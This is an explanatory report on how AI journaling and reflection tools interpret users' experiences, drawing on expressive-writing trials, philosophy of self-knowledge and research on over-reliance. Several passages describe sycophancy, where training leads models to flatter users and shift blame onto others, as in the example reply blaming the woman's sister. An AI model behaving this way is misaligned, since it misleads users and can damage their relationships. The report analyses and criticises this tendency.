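# Over-reliance on AI interpretation in guided reflection tools, and the user's own meaning-making

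## What guided reflection tools do

A guided reflection tool is software that prompts, structures or responds to a person's thinking about their own experience. Examples include journaling apps such as Day One, Rosebud and Mindsera, and general chatbots such as ChatGPT when someone uses them to think through a quarrel or a change of job. Earlier tools mostly stored entries and charted moods. Newer ones can reply to what a person writes, using a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict how a passage continues.

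Research on guided reflection tools is recent. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics*, searched four databases for studies of emotion-tracking and reflection tools built around a language model. They found 45 from January 2020 to June 2026. Only one predates 2023, while 25 appeared in 2025 and 13 in the first half of 2026. Most participants were young people at universities. Just one study reported using GPT-5, so the published evidence lags behind the models people now use. Much everyday reflection also happens outside purpose-built apps. Kvietkute (2026), in *Conversational AI and the Temporal Ecology of Self-Reflection*, describes general chatbots as part diary and part responsive companion, because they keep what someone wrote and also offer interpretations of it.

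This report is about the interpretations that guided reflection tools offer. An interpretation is a statement of what an experience, feeling or pattern of behaviour means or why it occurred. Questions about an experience and plain records of it are not interpretations.

In a hypothetical case, a woman types two sentences into her journal app late in the evening, saying that she snapped at her sister on the phone and that she was tired. The app replies that she resents caring for their mother, whom her entry never mentioned. The reply may be right, partly right or wrong, and at that hour she may not have a better explanation of her own.

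### From the blank page to the stated motive

Other tools would have answered the same two sentences differently. The table orders them by how much they interpret.

| Kind of tool | What the woman would get back |
|---|---|
| Blank page | Nothing. The app saves the entry under the day's date. |
| Fixed prompts | "What went well today? What would you do differently?" The questions are the same every evening. |
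| Adaptive questions | "What were you and your sister talking about just before you snapped?" |
| Summaries and mood labels | "Conflict with sister. Mood: 60% irritation, 40% fatigue." |
| Stated interpretations | "You resent caring for your mother, and your sister got the anger." |

*Reflective Agency* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which compared six journaling apps, used Day One as its baseline for user freedom because it offers themed templates and otherwise leaves the page to the writer. Apple's Health app also lets users choose the label for a feeling. *AnnoSense* (2025) describes its "State of Mind" feature, in which people first mark a mood as positive or negative and then pick specific emotions from a list Apple wrote.

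Adaptive questions depend on what the person has just written. The chatbot in *Scales, Reflections, and Conversations* (2026) is meant for feelings that are ambiguous, still changing or hard to put into words. The user places the feeling in a quadrant and chooses from a list of emotions, then the chatbot asks follow-up questions to help refine the description. Questions can contain assumptions, though. "What made you so angry with her?" assumes the woman was angry when she wrote only that she was tired.

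Software that summarizes or labels an entry starts to interpret it. Kim and colleagues found that Mindsera automatically returns a breakdown such as "25% stress and 75% frustration". Some research prototypes don't need the user to write anything. Among the tools that Liu and colleagues reviewed, AutoJournaling infers feelings from a continuous stream of smartphone screenshots, and a smartwatch app called CLOUDS turns heart rate and context into a short narrative about mood. Even a label such as "irritation" interprets the phone call, and does so differently from "tired", though a label seems more modest than a statement of motive.

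At the far end, the software states a motive or pattern outright. One prototype in the same review writes psychodynamic evaluation reports, which explain a person by underlying conflicts and drives. EXPC Lab's *Augmentiary*, a journaling tool built for research, is gentler. It offers up to three possible meanings for a passage, written in the first person so that the user can continue from them. General chatbots have no fixed place in the table. The same chatbot may ask a question, summarise a week and explain a marriage in one conversation, depending on what the person requests, so the ordering describes replies better than it describes products.

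A second, independent difference is who supplies the words. Scaffolding prompts the person's own thinking, usually with questions, without supplying the conclusion or the wording. In co-writing, the AI supplies words or sentences that enter the person's text. Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Without Taking Over*, built both for a gratitude-writing exercise. Their scaffolding version waited for 20 seconds of inactivity, or for a request, and then asked something like "How has your friendship influenced or enhanced your experience with your hobby?" The co-writing version waited about one second and then offered to finish the sentence. After "Dear Baba, I just wanted to start off by saying", it suggested "thank you for always being there for me."

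A guided reflection tool can interpret a user's experience by completing her sentence. If she types "I snapped at my sister because" and the software offers "she leaves everything to me", it has suggested a motive in her own voice, which she can accept with one keypress.

### How a language model produces an interpretation

Several pieces of software produced the reply about the mother, although it looks like a single act of insight. More than one of these pieces can introduce the interpretation.

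In Augmentiary, the user writes an entry first, and the interpretation feature appears only after she has written enough and selected a passage. Mindsera and Rosebud, according to Kim and colleagues, present an AI-generated overview immediately after the entry. Of the 45 tools in Liu and colleagues' review, 27 take only text as input. Most of the others convert what they collect into text before the model receives it, for example by transcribing speech or using other software to estimate an emotion label from heart rate or brain activity. If the text includes the word "stressed", the model can't tell whether the person said it or software estimated it from sensor data.

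The next step is retrieval, in which the surrounding software finds relevant past entries and adds them to the model's input, because a language model does not by itself carry last month's entries into tonight's reply. Augmentiary looks up summaries of past entries that bear on the selected passage. When it finds too few, it uses a profile of the user's past experiences. General chatbots do something similar. Kvietkute distinguishes the stored transcript, which a person can reread, from the memory that a system carries between sessions. That memory holds summaries of earlier conversations and biographical details, which can shape a later reply without the person having called them up. This is how an answer about the sister comes to mention the mother. Three weeks earlier, the woman had written about driving her mother to the clinic and missing a friend's birthday.

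Some systems interpret at this stage, before the user sees a reply. *SGMem* (2025), a memory design for long-running chatbots, gives a model a list of facts about a user and instructs it to "abstract them into meaningful patterns or insights". The model may merge several records into one habit, and it must write each insight as a short statement that makes sense on its own. Four trips to the clinic could become "the user feels burdened by caring for her mother". If a later reply draws on that statement, it starts from a conclusion that the user never saw and so couldn't correct.

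The software then adds the developer's instructions, which the user normally does not see. These set the model's role and the tone and form of its answer. Both versions of Bui and colleagues' tool sent GPT-4o the writing task and the user's current draft, but different instructions made it ask questions in one version and supply sentences in the other. Augmentiary's pipeline selects three of nine approaches to making meaning and generates a brief reading from each, with an unfinished ending. An instruction to give one warm, insightful observation would make the same model more likely to give a single, settled interpretation of the same entry.

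Finally, the model extends this assembled text, piece by piece, with words that are likely to follow. "Resents" is likely here because, in the writing the model learned from, it often follows mentions of exhausted daughters, ailing mothers and sharp words to a sibling. This reflects real knowledge about people in general, but the process doesn't check whether it applies to this woman, which would require asking her. She also can't easily trace where the sentence came from. Kim and colleagues note that Rosebud's suggestions appear with no indication of whether they rest on earlier entries, the emotional tone of the wording or preset rules.

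Training can also make a model sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or balance. After a model's first training on text, developers commonly ask raters to compare two replies, or collect thumbs-up ratings from users, and then train the model further to make replies like the preferred ones more likely. People often prefer replies that say they were in the right, so this training can make such replies more likely along with better ones. A sycophantic reply to the woman might be, "You carry so much for everyone, and your sister should have noticed." This is also an interpretation, but it moves the blame to her sister, so the woman is less likely to argue with it than with the remark about resentment.

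### Meaning-making and the evidence from expressive writing

In meaning-making, a person connects an experience to their feelings, values, past and plans until it makes sense to them. For the woman, this might end in a discovery about her mother, or equally in the thought that she had slept badly and should ring her sister back. Writing does not guarantee that she will make sense of the experience. According to EXPC Lab's account of Augmentiary, a journal often remains a log of events, and reflection can slip into rumination, where a person repeats the same bleak thoughts without working through them. An interpretation from the tool might help her get past these problems. But if working out the meaning herself does some good, she could miss that benefit when the tool supplies an interpretation, even a correct one.

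The largest body of evidence on this comes from expressive writing, in which people write about an upsetting experience and get no reply. The psychologist James Pennebaker and his co-author Beall began this research in 1986 with an experiment on 46 healthy undergraduates, summarised in *Research on Expressive Writing in Psychology*. The students wrote for 15 minutes on four consecutive days. One group wrote about trivial topics, one about the facts of a trauma, one about the feelings around it, and one about both the facts and the feelings. The group that wrote about both made fewer visits to the health centre over the next six months.

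Pennebaker (1997), in *Writing About Emotional Experiences as a Therapeutic Process*, reviewed a decade of such trials. Participants were told to explore their deepest thoughts and feelings about an important emotional issue and to keep writing until the time was up. They received no feedback and put their pages into an anonymous-looking box. In one study, some students wrote on a "magic pad", which erases the writing when its cover is lifted. Their bodily and self-reported responses did not differ from those of students who handed in their pages.

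Why writing helps is less clear, and the answer matters for AI replies. Pennebaker first thought that holding back a painful experience is a strain, which disclosure relieves. If so, an app's interpretation would do little harm, since the user has already disclosed the experience by the time she reads it. However, people gained as much from writing about traumas they had already told others about, which counts against this explanation. A rival explanation is that writing helps by putting the experience in order. Across six studies, health improved most among writers whose use of causal words ("because", "reason") and insight words ("understand", "realize") rose from the first day to the last. Their essays began as poorly organised descriptions and ended as coherent stories. On this account, the app's reply intervenes in the process that produces the benefit. But the finding is a correlation,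 and people who were recovering anyway may have written more coherent stories.

Smyth, True and Souto (2001), in *Effects of Writing About Traumatic Experiences*, randomly assigned 116 students to write for 20 minutes about a neutral topic, to list in fragments their thoughts, feelings and sensations about the worst event of their lives, or to tell that event as a story with a beginning, middle and end. The lists and stories were equally long, emotional and personal. In follow-up calls over five weeks, the students who had written stories reported that illness restricted their activities less, while those who had written lists did not differ from the neutral group on any measure. This evidence is suggestive but thin, because the storytellers reported no fewer symptoms or intrusive thoughts, and they tried harder than the others to avoid thinking about the event.

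The average benefit of expressive writing shrank as trials accumulated. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, report this benefit as *d* or *g*, the difference between the writing and control groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. *Written Emotional Expression* (Smyth, 1998) pooled 13 studies of healthy people and found *d* = 0.47 across health, well-being and general functioning, although writers felt worse right after the sessions. Frattaroli's 2006 analysis of 146 studies found an average of 0.15.

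Expressive writing may have no effect on depression specifically. *Effects of expressive writing on depressive symptoms* (Reinhold, Bürkner and Holling, 2018) combined 39 trials in physically healthy adults without post-traumatic stress disorder and found *g* = −0.03 at the first follow-up, where a negative sign means fewer symptoms. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.16 to 0.09, so the data are consistent with a small benefit, a small harm or no effect. *The delayed, durable effect of expressive writing on depression, anxiety and stress* (Guo, 2023) pooled 31 trials with 4,012 participants and reported *g* = −0.12, an effect that emerged only after a delay. The two estimates are compatible, and neither gives much support to an app that promises a few evenings of journaling will relieve low mood.

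Average results may hide differences between people who engage with a writing exercise and people who don't. Rude, Lantrip and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing elusive expressive writing effects*, ran a trial with 833 students and used essay length as a rough measure of engagement. The conditions differed in depression two weeks later only among students who wrote longer essays. Even among these students, the standard instructions did no better than writing about time management. The version that worked opened with a message that painful emotions are common and pass, and that the writer should meet them with curiosity and kindness. This message guided students much as a good fixed prompt does, but left them to work out for themselves what their experience meant. The researchers did not assign essay length, so students who wrote more may have differed in motivation and in other ways.

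None of these trials compared an interpretation that people reached themselves with one that somebody gave them. The closest evidence comes from nine studies in which trained therapists conducted writing treatment for people with post-traumatic stress disorder. Reinhold and colleagues report a pooled effect of *g* = 0.81 for these studies, far above any effect of solitary writing in the larger analyses. Patients in a treatment programme are very different from people using a journal app, and a therapist does much more than interpret. But the result is evidence against any simple rule that writing helps only when nobody responds.

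## Who has authority over what an experience means

A therapist who interprets a patient's writing may help her, and an app might too. One objection to supplied interpretation would stand even then, because it concerns interpretive authority, the standing to settle what an experience means to the person who had it. The argument has three premises:

1. What an experience means to a person depends partly on how she herself interprets it.
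2. A tool that interprets the experience before she does settles part of its meaning for her.
3. She loses something by this, even when the interpretation is plausible.

If these claims are true, supplying an interpretation can wrong a person by bypassing her authority to decide what her own life means. It can also leave her worse off, if she ends up understanding less than she would have worked out alone. Either can happen without the other. If the woman had asked her app why she snapped at her sister, the answer would hardly have wronged her, but she might still have understood less than if she had worked it out herself.

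### How interpreting a feeling can change it

The idea that people help make the meaning of their own experiences owes much to the philosopher Charles Taylor. In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, Taylor (1971) argues that a situation always has meaning for someone, and only in relation to other things that matter to that person. The phone call may mean something different to the woman than to her sister. Its meaning for the woman also depends on how she sees earlier quarrels, her mother's illness and her own tiredness, so if her view of any of these changes, the meaning of the call can change too.

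Taylor argues that human beings are self-interpreting animals, whose interpretations partly make up the experience they interpret. He rejects the view that words only label feelings that were already there. A powerful novel can show a reader an emotion she had not been aware of, and Taylor sees no neat line between her new ability to identify it and a new ability to feel it. He also rejects the view that a feeling is whatever a person thinks it is. People can't force just any description on themselves, and others may be right to call a description inauthentic or wrong-headed even when the person gladly adopts it.

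In *Seeing my response under the new description allows me to experience it*, Carrigan (2024) quotes a passage from Taylor's later book *Cosmic Connections* that resembles the sister example. Someone is angry at what another person did and takes his anger for moral indignation. Then he sees that he was really disturbed by how bad the action made his own inaction look. The anger feels different under the new description, and he may be appalled at himself.

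An outsider's description doesn't have this effect unless the person comes to believe it. In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, the American philosopher Richard Moran (2004) explains why by distinguishing two kinds of question people ask about their own minds. A theoretical question, such as "What is it that I feel about him?", is about a state that already exists, and the person discovers the answer. A deliberative question, such as "What do I think about our chances of getting there on time?", is still open, and the person answers it by making up her mind. If she asks herself whether she believes it will rain, for example, she considers the sky rather than evidence about her own psychology. Moran calls an answer reached this way an avowal, and it commits her to the truth of what she says.

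To find out by this route whether she resents caring for her mother, the woman would think about the arrangement itself, including who drives to the clinic, who offered to, and whether that is fair. Nobody else can reach her conclusion for her. Critics object that Moran makes people's attitudes depend too much on deliberation, and people do often stay resentful after deciding that nobody did anything wrong. Still, her conclusion about fairness normally has some effect on how she feels afterwards.

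### Reflective agency

Kim and colleagues reach a similar position by drawing on other philosophers, with software in mind. They define reflective agency as the capacity to interpret and make meaning of one's experiences autonomously.

Some writers take from Aristotle the idea that an action is voluntary when it starts in the agent, who knows the circumstances. The model case is *prohairesis*, a deliberate choice guided by one's values. They infer that a user must remain the source of interpretation, even under emotional strain, and that software may erode that role if it reframes her experience without her asking or noticing. Aristotle also thought that character forms through repeated practice, which gives them a reason to see reflection as an exercise as well as a way to get answers.

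Martin Heidegger warned that technology tends to "enframe" the world, presenting everything as a resource to order, measure and optimise. Mindsera's percentage breakdown of a journal entry is a small example. Heidegger contrasted enframing with poetic revealing, in which something comes to light in its own way and keeps its ambiguity.

Don Ihde, a philosopher of technology, describes four ways in which people relate to tools. They look through glasses, read a thermometer, respond to a robot as if it were someone, and live with central heating without noticing it. People can relate to a journal app in all four ways at once. Ihde also argues that a technology usually has several stable uses but steers people towards some of them. Kim and colleagues derive five design principles from these sources.

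The step from Aristotle is the weakest. His account concerns who acts, and a person who takes a friend's advice still acts voluntarily. Similarly, someone who considers a suggested interpretation and adopts it could still be its source in Aristotle's sense. Ihde's view creates a different problem, because if tools always shape experience, no one has an untouched understanding of herself to protect. Even a dated blank page encourages her to think in days. Reflective agency is therefore more useful as a scale for comparing tools than as a line that software crosses when it first offers an interpretation.

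### People are often wrong about their own motives

The woman's authority looks doubtful if she is a poor judge of why she does things. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often are. In one of their studies, passers-by compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position as a reason, and when asked directly, almost all denied that it had mattered. Someone who had watched the whole series of choices would have understood what influenced them better than the people who made them.

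Some philosophers go further and deny that people have any privileged knowledge even of their own beliefs. Winokur (2022) lists Gopnik, Carruthers and Cassam among them. On this view, a person learns about her own mind in much the same way she learns about other people's. Defenders of privileged self-knowledge reply that the evidence allows other explanations.

Software can also detect something about a person before they realise it. The New World's *Everyday philosophy on knowing yourself* describes a woman named House whose Netflix recommendations seemed to reflect that she was bisexual before she realised it herself. Spotify suggested a playlist to her labelled "sapphic". As the article points out, many people who are neither gay nor bisexual enjoy the same films and music, so the same inference would often be wrong about someone else.

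All this weakens the woman's authority less than it seems to, because "You resent caring for your mother, and your sister got the anger" answers two questions. The first, what caused the outburst, is a theoretical question about a past event. The cause could be lack of sleep whatever she thinks, and her sister's observations or data from a sleep tracker may be better evidence of that than her own account. The stocking study concerns questions of this sort. The second question, whether she objects to how she and her sister share their mother's care, is deliberative, and until she has thought about it there may be no answer for an observer to discover. So her own interpretation helps to determine her present attitude to the experience, but not its cause. She can still be wrong about that attitude. Moran points out that someone known to vacillate can't simply announce what she thinks and ignore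 her record.

*Better than they know themselves?* makes a related argument about algorithms in general. It accepts that they may outperform people's self-knowledge, but holds that the way a person relates to herself, including her blind spots, is part of who she is. Someone who gained perfect knowledge of her by bypassing those limits would therefore not know her as the person she is.

Another complaint concerns the kind of evidence behind an automated verdict. *Listening to algorithms* (2024) compares algorithms used to judge what is in people's minds with those used in criminal law. In both settings, people feel entitled to be an exception to a verdict based on a certain kind of evidence. The paper defends this feeling with agentialism, roughly the view that people have authority over their attitudes because they are the ones who make up their minds. The same complaint applies to the sentence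 about resentment, which is based largely on other people's writing. But a friend's hunch may also be based on generalisations, and few people would say that friends should keep such hunches to themselves.

### When someone else interprets first

Friends, parents and priests have long told people what their experiences mean. Kvietkute, citing Doris, argues that people can't understand themselves very well alone, because they are only dimly aware of their own motives. In conversation, another person can question their explanations, so self-understanding is partly something people achieve together. Therapists can help because they offer ways of understanding an experience that the client did not already have.

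An AI's interpretation also doesn't settle what an experience means until the person adopts it. *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (Razeghi, 2026) treats a model's outputs as proposals that guide action only once a person has interpreted and used them.

Moran gives an example from psychoanalysis in which this last step is missing. An analyst has used evidence to convince a patient that she feels betrayed by someone. But when she asks herself whether he did betray her, she answers no or can't say. She can report the feeling but can't avow it. Analysts normally regard such "intellectual" acceptance as resistance. They want the patient to work the interpretation through until she acknowledges the attitude in a way that makes a felt difference to the rest of her mental life.

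A reflection tool can give a user an interpretation before she has any other, and late in the evening it may be the only one she considers. Even so, it is too strong to claim that the tool settles the meaning for her.

Moran's account also casts doubt on an obvious way an app could help her decide, which is to list six entries in which she sounded weary of the clinic. Moran argues that more and better evidence about herself won't enable a person to avow an attitude. He compares this to someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to take a job, dislikes the result and tosses again to make sure. The second toss can't help, because the coin decides the matter only as long as she is willing to be bound by it. She needs to think about the job. *First‐Person Authority and Self‐Knowledge as an Achievement* (2010) shares much of Moran's view but objects that his division between the theoretical and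 deliberative attitudes does not fit psychoanalytic practice. The two are hard to keep apart in ordinary life, too. The list of entries might remind the woman of the birthday she missed and start her thinking about whether the arrangement is fair.

A friend's interpretations are nevertheless easier to revise than software's. A friend may know the sister, and the woman may have learned which of the friend's opinions to discount. Kvietkute adds that a friend's view may change over several months, whereas a stored formulation does not change. Kvietkute also suggests that when a system both keeps a record and answers, it may lend earlier formulations "a witness's authority". If the app mentions resentment again in the spring, the woman may take this as confirmation, although the app is only repeating its own interpretation from the winter.

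*Epistemic media and critical knowledge about the self* distinguishes digital platforms from earlier media of self-knowledge because the platforms exclude self-reflection. That describes a recommendation feed better than a journal app, which at least begins with something the user wrote about herself.

### What research on therapists shows

Doubts about therapists' interpretations are much older than language models. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum repeated his charge that a patient's supposed insight into her own history "reflects the patient's conversion to the therapist's interpretation". If he is right, her agreement with an interpretation is poor evidence that it is correct.

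Høglend and colleagues (2006), in *Analysis of the Patient-Therapist Relationship in Dynamic Psychotherapy*, randomly assigned 100 outpatients to a year of therapy with or without transference interpretations, which explain what is going on between patient and therapist. On average, the two groups did equally well. Patients with a long history of poor relationships did better with the interpretations, contrary to the common clinical belief that these patients are too fragile for such interpretations.

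The accuracy of an interpretation also seems to matter. In *The Accuracy of Therapists' Interpretations and the Outcome of Dynamic Psychotherapy*, Crits-Christoph, Cooper and Luborsky (1988) studied 43 patients and found that outcomes were better when the therapist's interpretations matched the relationship pattern that independent judges had found in session transcripts.

Evidence also supports guided questioning. In cognitive therapy, Socratic questioning uses a series of questions to lead patients to examine their own conclusions. In *Therapist Use of Socratic Questioning Predicts Session-to-Session Symptom Change*, Braun and colleagues (2015) followed 55 patients with depression and found that their symptoms improved more after sessions in which the therapist used more Socratic questioning.

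None of these studies compared interpretations with questions directly. Therapists in Høglend's comparison group still offered interpretations, but only about relationships outside the therapy room. The other two studies are correlational, and therapists may find it easier to question well or interpret accurately when a patient is already improving. The evidence therefore gives no general reason to prefer questions. Questions aren't neutral either, since a patient may hear "What did you feel?" as an accusation or a kindness, depending on how she regards her therapist. If accuracy matters, though, an app that interprets two sentences is at a disadvantage to a therapist, who has hours of conversation in which to find out whether an interpretation fits.

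### Oracles and ambiguity

Comparing AI to an oracle suggests that the form of an answer matters as much as its accuracy. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) argue that people who consulted an oracle, such as the one at Delphi in ancient Greece, benefited from working out what to ask and examining their own reaction to an ambiguous reply, rather than from the reply itself. They cite research in which people's feelings about the result of a coin toss reflected what they had already preferred. On this account, an oracle is much more useful for prompting people to reflect than for deciding for them.

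If the woman had received the reply "The one who carries the water is thirsty," she would have had to decide whether this meant her, her sister or her mother, and she would have learned something from her choice. She can only agree or disagree with "You resent caring for your mother."

Cheng and colleagues see two further differences between a language model and a coin toss. The model answers immediately, at any hour, and tends to fill in missing details instead of asking about them. Its replies also depend partly on what the person hopes to hear. The job she wants doesn't affect how the coin lands, but a sycophantic model may reinforce the preference her question reveals.

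The psychology here is more convincing than the history. Joseph Fontenrose, who catalogued the responses from Delphi in 1978, concluded that the historical ones were mostly plain instructions, often about religious practice, and that the famous riddles are largely legend. Ambiguity also doesn't guarantee a good interpretation. In Herodotus's story, the oracle tells King Croesus that if he attacks Persia, he will destroy a great empire. Croesus assumes this means Persia's empire, but his attack leads to the fall of his own.

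Cheng and colleagues also mention a study in which an AI system's inferences about its users prompted self-reflection whether or not the inferences were accurate. So a definite statement can also prompt reflection, provided the user is inclined to argue with it. A confident interpretation may do the most harm to someone who is tired, or who assumes the software knows more than she does.

### Relief and authorship

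Moran would say that if the woman accepts the app's interpretation, even a plausible one, she risks losing the ability to speak for her own feelings. A patient who is told that she feels betrayed, but can neither endorse nor reject the feeling, has information that might as well be about someone else. According to *Moran on self-knowledge and practical agency*, he regards the lack of this capacity as an "ethically damaging defect". But accepting one interpretation doesn't take the capacity away. The Aristotelian point about practice fits better, since a person who seldom interprets her own experience may get worse at it. That loss would build up gradually over many evenings.

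However, an explanation that the woman did not write might still bring relief by letting her stop replaying the phone call and go to sleep. Aristotle's example of choice under pressure supports her accepting it. A sailor who throws his cargo overboard in a storm gives up something he values, but he does so voluntarily, to save the ship. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that software may justifiably help people at emotionally difficult moments, as long as those people keep their own reflective judgement. It would be odd to insist that someone in distress at midnight go without comfort until she has written an explanation herself.

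People rarely work out the meaning of an experience entirely on their own. They learn the words for their feelings from families, friends and novels, and few value an insight less because they found it in a book.

Relief counts for less when the interpretation bears on a decision. If the woman is about to tell her sister that she can't go on driving to the clinic, she will have to explain and perhaps defend her reasons, and an explanation taken from the AI may not hold up. An interpretation that brings her relief can also harm someone else. "Your sister should have noticed" may help her sleep but make the next phone call worse. So a plausible interpretation can involve a real loss that is still worth accepting, but this is more likely when it concerns a passing mood than when it concerns what she owes her family.

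### If the app is right, and if it is wrong

Suppose the woman does resent caring for her mother but would never have said so unprompted. She may end up like Moran's patient, persuaded by the evidence but unable to find any grievance when she thinks about her mother. "Apparently I resent my mum" would then be something she knows about herself the way she knows her blood type. Or she may spend a week noticing who does the driving and conclude that the arrangement is unfair. By then she can state the resentment and defend it, and it hardly matters that software mentioned it first. Working through the resentment could also ease it, for example if she decides that her sister is doing what she can.

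One proposal in philosophy is that an expert's knowledge of someone else's mind is sometimes anticipatory, meaning that the expert knows what the person would come to think if she reflected in certain ways. She can't accept this on trust, because she has not yet done the reflecting, but the expert can prompt her to start. A tool that asked only how the woman's day had gone might never have brought up her mother, and she would have been worse off. House received a gentler prompt, in the form of recommended films and songs. These didn't state a conclusion, and she reached it herself.

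Suppose the app is wrong and the woman would have snapped at anyone after four hours of sleep. She believes its explanation anyway because it is well phrased and fits what she once wrote about the clinic. Razeghi calls this mistake interpretive misplacement, in which people treat fluent output as settled meaning without seeing the defensible alternatives or being able to trace what supports it. His examples come from law, education and public argument, where colleagues or opponents may eventually object. Nobody is likely to object to a private journal entry, and in experiments people have accepted false feedback about themselves.

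Because interpreting a feeling can change it, the mistake may also become harder to detect over time. Moran observes that some self-descriptions come true when a person believes them. For example, someone who takes herself to be ambivalent is, to that extent, ambivalent. He doesn't think mental life generally works this way, but resentment may come close. If the woman starts to look for unfairness in every trip to the clinic, she will find some, and within a month the sentence could be true of her, though it would still be false about the phone call.

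She can't tell which situation she is in from the fact that she agrees, since she agrees in both. But she can check whether her agreement responds to new experience. Suppose she sleeps well for a week and finds that she doesn't mind the drive. She now has a reason to reconsider if she agreed because of what she thought about her mother and sister, but if she agreed because the sentence sounded wise, she may not notice that anything has changed.

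## What counts as over-reliance when no answer is correct

The woman can't tell from her own agreement whether the app's explanation is right, and a researcher who watches her agree can hardly tell either. To say that she relied on the app too much, the researcher needs a standard. Over-reliance means handing over more interpretation or judgement than is good for the person, and people disagree about what counts as good for the person when nobody can look up the right answer.

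Most experiments avoid this disagreement by using tasks that have a right answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 of them. In the simplest scheme, people over-rely when they accept incorrect advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. For example, a nurse over-relies if she correctly sees no fracture on an X-ray, then changes her mind when an AI wrongly reports one. If she had wrongly seen a fracture before the AI reported it, this scheme would still record over-reliance, although the AI didn't change her answer. A scheme from 2023 excludes such cases and counts only those in which either the person's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both. It requires people to answer before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 studies.

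Both schemes need a known correct answer. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) give a common definition in which a person over-relies by either adopting a wrong output or delegating to a system when delegation is undesirable. Only the first part requires a correct answer. They add that over-reliance is harder to detect, and potentially more consequential, in life choices and ethical judgements. The second part of the definition covers these cases, but someone still has to decide when delegation is undesirable.

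### Weight of advice

Researchers can measure how far advice moves people without knowing the right answer. The usual measure is the weight of advice, which *GPT has become financially literate* (2023) credits to Harvey and Fischer's work in 1997:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose the app asks the woman to rate her anger at her sister from 0 to 10, and she enters 3. The app, which has her journal entry, rates it 7. She thinks again and enters 5. She has moved two of the four points between her first rating and the app's, so the weight is (5 − 3) / (7 − 3) = 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the app and stayed at 3, 1 if she had adopted its rating of 7, and −0.25 if she had reacted against it and entered 2.

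She has taken advice rather well by the standards of this research. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) put the usual average weight given to advice at 0.2 to 0.3, and Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, also found that people tend to weight their own opinion above an adviser's. Researchers often regard this as a bias, because averaging two independent estimates usually cancels out some of the error in each. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, a weight of 0.5 is generally rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent of the person's first estimate.

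The app's 7 isn't independent, since it rests on what the woman wrote. More importantly, this reasoning assumes that both figures estimate a true value. The assumption is visible in the mathematics of *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), where a weight *w* corresponds to a ratio *r* = *w* / (1 − *w*), and *r* is how precise the person takes the advice to be, relative to her own first estimate. A weight of 0.25 gives *r* = 1/3. The woman's 0.5 gives *r* = 1, so she would be treating the app as being as precise about her anger as she is. But an estimate is precise only if it tends to fall close to a true value. In the financial literacy study, participants calculated the monthly payment needed to reach a goal, saw GPT's answer and then answered again. The problem had one numeric solution, so anyone could check whether a changed answer was better.

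No such solution exists for the woman's anger. The best evidence of how angry she is is her own report, and her report is what moved. At least four things could have happened between the 3 and the 5:

- She understated her anger at first, and the app's figure helped her notice the rest of it.
- The app's figure made her angrier, so 3 was accurate when she entered it and 5 was accurate a minute later.
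- She is no angrier than before, but she deferred to the software.
- She decided that most people would call this much anger a 5, and started using the scale differently.

The first is an improvement and the third is a mistake, but the weight is 0.5 in every case. Her pulse wouldn't settle the matter either, because fright or climbing the stairs could also make her heart race. Even asking for the first rating may change what the researcher is trying to measure. She wrote only that she had snapped and was tired, and may not have had a view about how angry she was until the app asked.

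Weight of advice also works badly when the tool agrees with the user, as sycophantic tools tend to do. If she enters 7 and the app says 7, the formula divides by zero. If she enters 3, the app says 4 and she moves to 5, the weight is 2, although she has moved no further than before. Agreement can also have effects that the formula misses. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), which concerns AI advisers on personal and moral questions, cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. The woman could become much more certain that her sister was to blame without changing her rating. And most interpretations aren't ratings, so the distance between "I was tired" and "You resent caring for your mother" can't be measured in points.

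The measure can still detect influence. If a researcher had the app show a rating of 7 to a random half of its users and 2 to the rest, the gap between the two groups' final ratings would show how much the app's rating had influenced them. It would not show whether they were worse off for it, but researchers have proposed three ways to judge that when there is no correct answer.

### What the person handed over

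One option is to judge over-reliance by what the person asked for rather than by the answer. Cheng and colleagues, who compared language models to oracles, sort requests on subjective personal questions this way. An oracle request asks AI to supply the interpretation, judgement, decision or script. For each of four oracle roles, they describe a counterpart in which the AI provides information or technical help and the person still does the interpreting or deciding. The examples here adapt theirs to the quarrel with the sister.

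| Task | Oracle role | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Why did I snap at my sister?" | Contextualizer: "What are some common reasons people snap at family?" |
| Judging what is right or reasonable | Evaluator: "Was I unfair to her?" | Deliberator: "What might affect whether that was fair?" |
| Choosing an action | Decision-maker: "Should I stop driving Mum to the clinic?" | Strategist: "What are some ways we could share the driving?" |
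| Acting, by writing something | Ghost-writer: "Write her an apology." | Editor: "Here's my apology. Make it shorter." |

The typology started from nine roles that earlier researchers had identified in requests for relationship advice. Five coauthors merged these roles and extended them to other topics, then read real requests in batches of 100 until no new roles appeared. They had to settle many borderline cases. For example, they classified asking for "a good place to start" as using the AI as a strategist, because the request does not seek one definitive answer.

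To apply the typology to large collections of chats, the team instructed a language model to label each message. They checked it against two expert annotators, who independently labelled 219 messages with one of the eight roles or "not applicable". The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.67. Their raw agreement was just above 0.70, and guessing at random among nine labels would give 0.11, so kappa should be roughly (0.70 − 0.11) / (1 − 0.11) = 0.66. Researchers conventionally call a kappa of this size substantial agreement, but the annotators still disagreed on more than a quarter of the messages, partly because a message such as "Was I unfair, and what should I say to her?" makes two requests and can have only one label. The model agreed with each annotator about as well as they agreed with each other.

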